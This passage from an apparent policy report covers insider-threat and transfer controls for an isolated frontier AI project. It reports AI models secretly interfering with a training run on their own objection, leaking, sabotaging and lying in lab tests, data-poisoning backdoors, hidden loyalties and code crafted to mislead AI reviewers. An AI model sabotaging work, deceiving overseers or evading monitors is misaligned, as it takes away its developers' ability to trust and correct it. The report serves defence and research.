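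Another weakness, which matters more for sabotage, is that the levels depend largely on access to models and infrastructure. A developer worried about sabotage would have to place the people who design experiments and report their results at a higher level than their access to weights alone would suggest.

### Continuing checks and the Human Reliability Program

Most known spies turned after they were hired, so later checks are at least as important as the first. For decades, the US government reinvestigated people with top-secret clearances every five years and relied mainly on them to report their own problems in between. According to Lang, some convicted spies told researchers that they saw each interval as a five-year opportunity to spy. Some spied more intensively and planned to leave before the next check.

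A stricter American model is the Human Reliability Program, which the Department of Energy runs for people who work with nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons-usable material. It also covers some other positions whose holders could do comparable damage. The rules appear in eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, part of the online code of US federal regulations. Everyone in the programme must already hold a high-level clearance and must pass four reviews a year apart at most:

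- a review by their supervisor
- a medical assessment, which includes an interview with a psychologist
- a management evaluation, which takes in random drug and alcohol tests
- a review of their security file.

They also take a written psychological test when they join and every third year. Anyone who has been on sick leave for five working days or more must see the programme's medical staff before returning to normal duties. Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

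The programme checks for anything that might impair a person's judgement, including illness, stress and drinking, so it can flag people who are struggling but have no intention of betraying anyone. The SL5 draft focuses more on access, outside ties and conduct on the company's systems. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021), a British framework, also combines screening before hire with continuing checks, and adds standards for investigations and security culture.

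The American programme is strict about access but fairly lenient about employment. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off sensitive duties immediately and tell management within 24 hours. Any doubt about eligibility counts against the employee. But temporary removal is not a finding of unfitness and is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. Managers must confirm the removal in writing within five business days and can reinstate the person after looking into the concern.

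AI developers could copy this part of the programme without new laws. Staff have less reason to keep quiet about a colleague if a report leads to a few weeks of other work on full pay than if it might end the colleague's career. Fear of an overreaction was one reason people in Jack Teixeira's unit did not report everything they knew.

AI developers would find the medical and drug checks much harder to copy. The nuclear programme is backed by federal regulation and requires its members to sign waivers, but a company that imposed such checks on its own would face limits under employment law and might lose engineers to less intrusive competitors. The regulation also sets out only the programme's requirements, so it isn't evidence of how many saboteurs the programme has stopped.

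Before managers add a position to the programme, they must consider whether another control would make this unnecessary. An AI developer could similarly reduce the burden of personnel controls by redesigning a job so that it no longer requires direct access to the weights, and then sparing the person who does it the most intrusive checks.

### Can developers vet foreign researchers without excluding them?

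Many of the people AI developers would have to vet come from abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share of foreign nationals must be smaller.

The position of foreign staff at American AI developers became less secure in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for all users. It also cut off access for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American developers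 from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

Just Security argues against both a ban and a lack of checks. It proposes that developers use technology control plans, which defence and semiconductor companies have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to sensitive technology. The depth of vetting would depend on what a person could reach:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists.
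- People who use unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, would face a review of their foreign ties.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous checks, including a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

The middle group's review would follow existing rules for defence exports, under which reviewers check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with a country's agents or citizens. The test is in principle based on conduct rather than citizenship, but a researcher whose parents live in China will have continuing contact with Chinese citizens. Reviewers would need to distinguish family ties from suspicious contacts, or the test could exclude nearly the same people as a ban.

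Even with good vetting, giving some foreign employees access to controlled technology would remain difficult. Existing licence exceptions cover citizens of some partner countries but not of China, so a developer might have to apply for a separate licence for each Chinese employee who needs that access. The government's policy is to refuse such licences for military technical data. Just Security suggests keeping these employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons-related information, but letting them use models in other work.

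The known insider cases do not settle the dispute. Hanssen, Montes, Snowden and Teixeira were all Americans, so citizenship does not guarantee loyalty. But American clearances go only to citizens, so most people in a position to betray US secrets were bound to be American. The stronger argument for graduated vetting is that a ban would remove many of the researchers developers depend on, while doing nothing about citizens with grievances or debts.

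A government memorandum issued a week before the letter to Anthropic listed personnel vetting among the ways agencies could help AI companies. If agencies provide that help, it would partly address the doubts Thiergart and colleagues have about private checks.

### Compartmentation

Compartmentation limits how much one person can steal or damage. It also limits the information an outside model could get from any one employee about an isolated project. Gekker and colleagues recommend that developers enforce it with technical controls, so that even cleared employees cannot open material their jobs don't require.

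Restricting access to a system lowers the chance that someone who can reach it is compromised. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 1,000 staff and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, meaning that they would do what an outsider wants, knowingly or not. If all 1,000 can reach the system, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. If only 20 can reach it, the chance is about 2%.

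The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1% rate. Lang puts the rate of known espionage at about one in 100,000 clearance holders. At that rate, the chance of at least one compromised person among 1,000 would be only about 1%. But Lang's figure counts only convicted spies, so it leaves out spies who were never caught, saboteurs, and people who did harm without knowing it.

Compartmentation can also hide sabotage, because fewer people see enough of a project to notice that its results make no sense. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive rules slow research, put off talented applicants and create single points of failure, where work depends on one person. Such points are especially attractive to saboteurs. A developer could reduce this danger by having a second team, cleared for the same compartment, check important results.

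The SL5 draft places stricter controls on model weights than on the research around them. Code must pass testing and be digitally signed before it can run with direct access to protected models. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers and AI models may run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of the code. This avoids slowing research, but it leaves experiments less protected against tampering than models are against theft.

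### How much does a second person help?

The two-person rule guards against someone who acts alone, whether from malice or by mistake. In the SL5 draft, it applies particularly to operations on protected models and their cryptographic keys. When an operation involves weights, at least one of the two people must be a SenL-5 custodian. Software can enforce the rule by splitting a key between two people so that neither can use it without the other. Companies decide which other actions the rule covers, and one that feared sabotage would want to include changes to training data and to the code that measures results.

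In the illustration above, each employee had a 0.1% chance of being compromised. If two signatories are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Requiring a second signature therefore makes the risk 1,000 times smaller.

Now suppose that compromise of one signatory has a correlation of 0.1 with compromise of the other, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that either both are compromised or neither is. If each has the same probability *p* of being compromised and the correlation is *r*, the chance that both are compromised is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). This is about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times higher than with independent signatories. If one is compromised, the chance that the other is too is about 10%, up from 0.1% without the correlation.

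Even the independent figure holds only if a compromised employee can't choose a partner. Among 1,000 staff, there is about a 26% chance that at least two are compromised. If two of them can find each other and sign together, the rule fails. The SL5 draft reproduces guidance from the US standards institute that suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. Assigning the second person at random would help for the same reason.

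Two people may both be compromised because they share a grievance or a recruiter, or because one persuades the other. Bunn and Sagan report that the two guards who killed Indira Gandhi conspired, although one had long served as her bodyguard and the other was new. In the Northern Bank robbery, both managers complied under coercion, at least according to the account that the court accepted.

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) applies this reasoning to guards at nuclear sites and argues that adding more of them may reduce security in three ways: a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once (a "common-mode error"), each guard can leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer can take greater risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan) tests these ideas in a computer simulation of a simplified security system, and the results support two of the three, including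 common-mode error. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but not how often real guards fail in these ways.

Two honest signatories could both approve an unsafe change if they rely on the same adviser. Suppose one engineer asks an outside AI model whether a change to the training code is safe, and the engineer who must approve it asks the same model. If the model gives both the same wrong answer, they may both sign in good faith. A trusted senior colleague could mislead them just as easily, but one AI model can advise far more people at once, including people who have never met.

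With a correlation of 1, the second signature adds nothing. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between colleagues who rely on the same model, and it probably varies a lot with the task. It should be low when the second person can run a decisive test, and much higher when both are judging which line of research looks promising.

The two-person rule depends more on the two people judging independently than on the number of signatures. The second person should form a view from the original evidence before hearing what the first thinks, and should not rely on the first person's adviser. This takes longer than glancing at a colleague's work and signing, so a developer could do it only for the most important decisions.

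### Monitoring, privacy and resentment

Monitoring can catch harm in progress and may deter people who expect to get caught. The SL5 draft calls for an insider threat team drawn from information security, personnel security, physical security, legal and human resources. Its members could connect unusual file access with, for example, a recent dispute at work. If the signs look serious enough, the company can suspend the person's access.

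Technical monitoring misses a great deal. Lang cites a study of people who removed sensitive material from US government control, in which 73% did not use technology to get it out. Their most common method was to hide it in a bag or in their clothing.

Monitoring also produces many false alarms when real cases are rare. If one person in 100,000 is a spy, a system that flags 99% of spies and 1% of innocent staff will flag roughly 1,000 innocent people for each spy. Lang concludes that there are too few cases of espionage to build a reliable model for predicting it.

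Individual signs are also ambiguous. An employee who slurs their words may be drunk or have low blood sugar, and one who opens files unrelated to their job may be stealing them or just curious. Lang therefore puts more weight on the investigation after an alarm, when someone with good judgement has to find out which explanation is true. Investigating a few alarms carefully is probably more useful than raising thousands that nobody has time to examine.

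Employment and privacy laws restrict vetting and monitoring. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer that commissions certain background reports must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. An expert on economic espionage told a US Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Thiergart and colleagues list California and Illinois privacy laws among the obstacles to monitoring.

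Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either change would make it harder for employees to correct mistakes, since they might never see the evidence against them. The Human Reliability Program offers a partial compromise. Managers who revoke someone's certification must give reasons and explain how to seek a review, but they can withhold parts of the report if the law allows.

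Surveillance might also create the resentment it is supposed to detect. The evidence is indirect. Saboteurs have often acted after a bad experience at work, but Bunn and Sagan's examples do not include monitoring. Still, an employee who already feels mistreated is unlikely to welcome closer monitoring. Developers can limit the harm by telling staff what they monitor, monitoring sensitive systems more closely than private lives, and applying the same rules to executives.

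### Reporting approaches and grievances

Colleagues often notice trouble before any software does, but many keep it to themselves. According to Lang, people may not want to inform on a friend or get them fired, may fear retaliation, or may assume that someone else has already reported the problem. Some do not know what to report or what will happen if they do. Lang recommends a clear reporting process that has visible outcomes, does not punish the person concerned, and emphasizes helping colleagues who are struggling.

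Reports also have to stay on record. The US Army kept its detailed files on Nidal Hasan, the Fort Hood gunman, only at his local post and destroyed such files when an officer moved. His next supervisors could not see that others had also worried about him. To avoid this, an isolated project should have one office that sees the reports from every compartment.

Staff need a quick way to get help when outsiders approach or threaten them, because an early report might let the company or the police step in. Nevo calls for clear procedures for AI company staff to contact government agencies about threats and suspicious activity. He adds that people who could single-handedly undermine important systems may eventually need special protection.

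These channels should also cover approaches by AI models. The reporting obligations in the SL5 draft include foreign contacts and travel, but a conversation with a chatbot falls under neither. A developer could ask staff to report any outside model that encourages them to break a rule, hide something from colleagues or reveal details of the isolated project. Staff would be more willing to report if they did not face punishment for having consulted the model. One report might reveal little, but several employees receiving similar advice would be worth investigating.

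Employees need a separate way to raise grievances with someone outside their own team. Tian Keyu says he acted only after his team's complaints at ByteDance had achieved nothing. A fair hearing might not have stopped him, but hearing complaints costs far less than losing training runs. Employees also need an independent reviewer inside the project who can hear safety concerns. The simulated researcher whom Claude coached eventually took such concerns to outsiders, and an internal reviewer would give employees a better option.

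### Leaving procedures

Departures are risky because people who leave may be angry, have a new employer, or both. The developer should withdraw accounts, keys and passes as soon as someone's employment ends or, if it is dismissing them, before it tells them. It should also search for unrecorded access, since some infrastructure saboteurs had created hidden ways into their employers' systems.

Reviewing a departing worker's recent activity is useful even when they leave on good terms. The spies who planned to leave before their next reinvestigation would have escaped a system that relied only on scheduled checks, and Linwei Ding had already resigned when Google found his year of uploads. To detect sabotage, the review should cover changes to code and data as well as copied files. If the developer finds tampering, it will need the original versions to work out which results it can still trust.

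Withdrawing access does not remove what people remember. Eleven people in the study of removed material took nothing physical, but memorised information and passed it on later. The SL5 draft would impose restrictions on SenL-5 staff after they leave, which might delay a move to a competitor or make it easier to take them to court. The restrictions would do little to stop a former employee from telling a new colleague or an AI model how the project works.

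## Which procedures should govern what crosses the gap?

Everything that enters an isolated AI project should go through one controlled route, where staff approve, quarantine and screen it, and record who brought it in. Code should also need a digital signature before it can run alongside the model weights, and a physical limit should cap how much data can leave. Official rules and the draft SL5 standard cover most of these steps. They do much less about hostile content that looks normal, which nobody can yet detect reliably, and about advice from outside AI models that staff bring in from memory.

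### Bringing an item in

An engineer may need to bring a software update into the isolated network on a USB drive. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a guide for industrial control systems like those at Natanz, advises organisations to forbid such drives except for authorised people and purposes. Staff should use only devices that the organisation bought. Each device should have a label showing who may use it, on which network and for what, and staff should lock it away between uses. The organisation should also disable or physically block any ports it doesn't need.

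Unlike the Pentagon's 2008 ban, these rules let people keep using removable media for work. Enforcing them at Natanz might have stopped contractors from connecting their own infected USB sticks, but would have done less against a supplier whose product already contained the malware.

The engineer then compares the delivered file's hash with the supplier's to check that nobody altered the file on the way. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code. A match doesn't show that the original was clean, so NIST also recommends scanning the drive before and after use.

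The SL5 draft adds a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where automated tools screen all outside data before it can enter the network. Data that fails goes into quarantine, where people review either all of it or a sample large enough to show whether the tools are working.

The draft is inconsistent about how much people should check. Its overview calls for both automated detection and human review of outside data, but its detailed rules require human review only of data that the tools flagged or could not process. Nobody would then look at hostile data that the tools missed. A developer could reduce this weakness by having reviewers also read a random sample of the data that passed.

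Automatic screening still fails against sophisticated attackers, and Thiergart and colleagues call the reliable detection of hostile content "an open research problem". They require the staging area anyway and want developers to fund research into better detection, but they are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. For now, screening is more likely to stop careless or moderately skilled attackers than the state operations SL5 is meant to withstand. The draft also requires developers to record which detector version screened each item, so that they can rescan old data when the tools improve.

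The last step is to log the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, recommends recording who authorised each transfer, what moved, where, when, why and how. At least once a month, staff must check all the logs of secret and top-secret systems and some of the logs of other systems.

The Australian rules are stricter about exports than imports. A trustworthy source must review and sign data before it leaves a secret system, while imported data needs only a scan, and a review if it fails the scan. This makes sense if the main worry is losing secrets, but a project that feared sabotage would have good reason to require a signature for imports too.

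### Weight enclaves and signed code

The SL5 draft places the most valuable models inside a second boundary, called a weight enclave. This is a separately isolated part of the network that contains model weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those that train, run or examine a model. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may directly connect one enclave to another.

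The draft allows only tested and signed code to run in an enclave. Only the holder of a secret key can sign code, but others can verify the signature. The AI chips themselves must reject unsigned code, even if an attacker controls the computer they are in. The draft also bans interactive coding inside enclaves, so a researcher cannot type in a quick change and run it.

A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the approver understood it. After an incident, investigators can use it to establish which version ran and who approved it. Experiments outside the enclaves can run without a signature, so tampering there would be harder to trace.

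### Sending an item out

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights take up *S* bytes and the limit is *R* bytes per second, copying them out takes at least *S* / *R* seconds. For example, if the weights take up two terabytes and the developer wants copying them out to take at least a year, the limit would have to be about 63 kilobytes per second. At roughly three kilobytes a page, that still allows about 20 pages of plain text per second, so researchers could receive written results without much trouble.

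The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Otherwise, Thiergart and colleagues say, developers would need different controls. They leave the exact figure to each developer. To stay within the limit, a developer could process results inside the enclave and send out only a summary. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media.

A limit on transfer speed does almost nothing to protect ideas, so people also need to review what leaves the project as a whole. In the Australian system, staff who carry data out of a secret network must check its signature, search the text for keywords and look for markings that forbid its release. If any check fails, the data goes into quarantine.

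Exports also matter for sabotage, because an outsider can use them to learn what the project is doing and whether earlier interference worked. NIST mentions carrying logs out of an isolated network so that specialists elsewhere can diagnose a fault. If a supplier's engineer pasted such a log into an outside AI model, the model would receive information about the project's equipment and problems. The project could remove unnecessary details before exporting the log, or ask the supplier to diagnose the fault on site.

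### Training data

A few bad documents are hard to find in a very large dataset. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a study by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow much with model size. Frontier models are far larger, so the exact figure may not apply to them, but the result suggests that a bigger dataset does not reduce the danger.

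People cannot make up for weak filters by reading everything. Suppose a dataset contains 100 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a filter wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000. Reviewers would have to read about 7.5 billion words of harmless text. At 250 words a minute, that would take 250 people a working year.

The best defence for now is to keep good records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source and date of each document and, for text written by AI, which model produced it. They also recommend storing data where nobody can overwrite it, requiring several people to approve any change to a dataset, and regularly recalculating hashes to detect tampering. These measures make later tampering by an insider harder, and if a source turns out to be hostile, the developer can find everything that came from it. They don't remove poison that was already in the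 data when it arrived.

Insiders are a particular threat to the smaller datasets that developers use late in training to shape a model's behaviour. Most of this data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to alter it. Banerjee and Aarne think it probably gets less scrutiny than public web data, because companies expect attacks from the internet but may underestimate the risk from their own staff. An isolated project should not relax its checks just because a dataset came from a colleague or a paid supplier. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also advises developers to vet data suppliers rigorously.

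Developers can test a filter by planting samples it should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have weakened the filter. Such tests are worthless if the people being tested know about them in advance, as the guards at Y-12 did.

### Third-party models and hidden loyalties

An isolated project might bring in another company's model to write code, generate training data or check results. That model could contain hidden changes that make it serve an attacker's interests, which Banerjee and Aarne call "model subversion". In the simplest case, the model has a consistent political bias, which testers can find by asking it enough questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it appears only under particular conditions. The most serious case is a secret loyalty, in which the model schemes for the attacker in many situations without a trigger.

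Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and independence for this last kind of scheming but may develop both in the near future. In the July 2026 simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a training run, which suggests that this may not take long. However, Gemini was acting on its own objection, not for an attacker.

Ordinary testing is a poor safeguard. According to Banerjee and Aarne, tests that only look at a model's answers are unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, similarly found that Chinese open-weight models can behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

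The committees spent seven months looking at American companies' use of Chinese models and found it hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so their spending records would reveal little. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

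The two committee chairmen's account of how these models spread is useful to an isolated project, which could easily import a model inside another supplier's software without knowing it. But widespread use is not evidence that any of these models has a secret loyalty, and the chairmen were also arguing for American alternatives, which gave them a reason to stress the dangers.

The committees acknowledged that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. An air gap offers a similar benefit, but neither measure changes how the model behaves, so a subverted model could still give bad advice or write flawed code inside the gap.

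*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report whose 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials". An isolated project could keep such a list, recording the origin and hash of every model it uses, including models inside other products. The report also recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban by country would be too narrow for an isolated project, because a hostile model could come from a competitor in the project's own country.

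One advantage of open weights is that the project can examine them. Banerjee and Aarne report that methods that look inside a model can often detect backdoors that ordinary testing misses, but these methods are expensive and attackers may learn to evade them. To limit the damage an imported model could do, the project should therefore give it narrow tasks, confine it to an isolated environment and monitor its reasoning and actions. A developer with good models of its own could avoid much of the risk by not importing others.

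### Code written with outside AI tools

AI now writes much of the code that a project might want to bring in. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025.

Screening is difficult because a model's good record in tests may not predict what it writes later. Banerjee and Aarne cite research showing that it is already feasible to build a model that writes insecure code only in certain conditions. Such a flaw can look like a common programming mistake. Nothing suggests that the main commercial coding tools contain such a backdoor.

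Developers could have another AI model review the code, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that hostile code may include content designed to mislead an AI reviewer. An AI reviewer can still catch many mistakes, but it should not give final approval to code that trains models or measures results.

The main defence is to treat AI-written code as outside code, even if a trusted employee carries it in. It should go through the staging area, with a record of which tool wrote it, and run first in a confined environment. Before it reaches a weight enclave, someone who understands it should test and sign it. If investigators later find that a model wrote harmful code, they will need the record to find everything else that model wrote.

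Developers could also write the code inside the gap with a model that runs there. They would import less, and outside companies would not see the project's questions. The project would then depend heavily on the internal model, so it would need to apply the same checks to that model's work.

### Advice from outside AI assistants

An engineer who reads an AI assistant's answer at home and remembers it at work the next day has carried information across the gap, with no file to scan. The Australian transfer rules and NIST's guide to removable media do not cover this, since they apply to data and devices. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected areas, which would keep out an assistant on a phone. It has no rule about what staff may ask an assistant elsewhere or what they should do with the answer.

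Public guidance is clearer about what people tell an AI assistant than about what they learn from it. RAND recommends training users not to enter sensitive information into AI systems. It also recommends regular security training to reduce overreliance on AI. However, its controls for AI system design do not specify which assistants staff may use or when they need a second opinion.

The US military has dealt with part of this problem by providing its own tool, GenAI.mil. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it has had more than 1.3 million users, and the navy has made it the standard service for sensitive but unclassified information. An approved tool gives an employer some control over which models people use and what records it keeps, but it does not make the models' advice correct.

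An isolated project could provide a good model inside the gap for questions about its work, and allow outside assistants for general questions that reveal nothing about the project. Staff should treat an outside assistant like a person without clearance and not mention unpublished results, technical problems or unhappy colleagues. Even a question that contains no secret data can reveal a lot, because it shows what the project is trying to do.

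The project should also require that, if an assistant's advice would change the training code, an important dataset or the direction of research, the engineer record where the idea came from and have a colleague check it independently. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees use models from different developers to check each other's work, so that one compromised developer cannot mislead everyone. This would help, although models trained on much of the same public data may share some mistakes.

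A record of where ideas came from would also show whether many failed experiments began with the same assistant's advice. The assistant might just be bad at the subject, but that would be useful for the project to know too.

### Should insider-risk programmes cover AI models?

In June 2026 Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposed that the US government extend its insider-risk programmes to AI models. They argue that a model with an insider's access may also be able to leak information or sabotage work. In laboratory tests, models have done both and have lied about their actions. Most official definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a programme may monitor every employee but not the models they work with.

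The Australian Signals Directorate's transfer guidelines have a similar omission. They make "human users" accountable for the transfers they carry out, but do not assign responsibility when an AI agent moves the data.

Under the proposal, agencies would test each model for harmful behaviour in conditions like those of its actual job. They would monitor it continuously, and block and report harmful actions. They would also restrict what it could do, so that even a model that got past the tests and monitors could not cause serious harm. The memo adds that agencies should decide in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access, much as they do for people with security clearances.

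Pistillo and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in an artificial test does not mean a model will misbehave at work. Apollo Research tests models for such misbehaviour, so it has a professional interest in more testing. The memo overstates the similarity when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. An employer can run a model through thousands of tests and replay its actions, which is impossible with an employee. On the other hand, a model has no career or freedom to lose, and if one copy has a hidden flaw, all the others probably have it too.

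The proposal would still suit an isolated project that uses AI models inside the gap. The SL5 draft describes misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat but leaves specific measures against them to later versions, and Apollo's three measures could supply some of those. They would not help with a model deployed outside the gap, because the project cannot monitor it or withdraw its access. The project has to rely on its staff to report suspicious advice from that model and check the rest.

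### How reproducing results helps to tell sabotage from error

Some sabotage will get past every screen, so a project also needs a way to find it afterwards. The simplest check is to run the same code on the same data on different machines. AI training involves some randomness, so even untampered runs rarely match exactly. The team therefore first needs several runs to learn how much variation is normal. If a new run falls well outside that range, something may be wrong with the machines, the recorded settings or how somebody reported the result.

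Even if the runs agree, the code or data they share could be at fault. A second team can test this by writing its own code from a description of the experiment and, where possible, using data from another source. If it gets a different result, investigators can look for the cause in the signed code versions and transfer logs.

The records may then help distinguish a mistake from sabotage. A harmful change that its author logged, explained and showed to a colleague is probably a mistake. A change that nobody authorised, or that somebody removed from the logs, is more suspicious. Neither pattern is proof, since careless people also skip procedures and a skilled saboteur may follow them.

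Repeating an entire frontier training run would usually be too expensive. If the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, it can instead repeat short stretches between them. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and auditors repeat 50 at random. If somebody tampered with 100 of the stretches, the auditors have a better than 99% chance of repeating at least one of them. If somebody tampered with only one, the chance is 5%. Spot checks are much better at finding widespread interference than at finding a single well-placed change.

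Even these checks are currently difficult. Banerjee and Aarne point out that auditors who cannot reproduce a training run exactly may struggle to rule out foul play, and that saving full records of every step would require enormous storage. They call for more research on both problems. For now, independent repetition is more practical for smaller experiments.

A project should repeat some of the failed experiments that led it to drop a promising line of research, as well as its successes. Teams have a reason to double-check a surprising success before spending money on it, but they may abandon a disappointing idea without another look. If a saboteur made a good idea appear to fail, the project might never find out.

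### Slow transfers and shortcuts

All these procedures take time, and people under pressure may avoid them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the measures they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them. Staff can resist too, as military officers did when the Pentagon banned thumb drives in 2008. An AI researcher who has to wait two weeks for a software package might be tempted to bring it in on a personal drive, or to rewrite it from memory with an outside assistant's help.

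A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. If the tools flag 100 items a day and reviewers can check only 90, the queue grows by ten items each day. After 90 working days, 900 items are waiting and a new request waits ten days. The project could make its filters less sensitive, but they would then miss more hostile content. Thiergart and colleagues let developers set these thresholds and recommend stricter ones for riskier material, such as training data and the code that runs the infrastructure. Reviewers could then spend less time on low-risk items.

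The project can also reduce the number of transfers. RAND recommends getting software from secure repositories that vet each package. Keeping a copy of such a repository inside the gap would let researchers install common tools immediately. OpenAI's stored copy of the web serves a similar purpose for models in training. Before launch, the project should ask researchers what they use most often, since each missing item will require another transfer request.

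Some requests will still be urgent, and if a project has no official fast route for them, staff will probably improvise one. A fast route could require two senior people to approve the transfer, restrict the item to a confined environment and leave the full review until the next day. Managers should track how long ordinary requests take and how often people use the fast route. They should also look into any sudden fall in requests, because staff may have found another way to bring items in.
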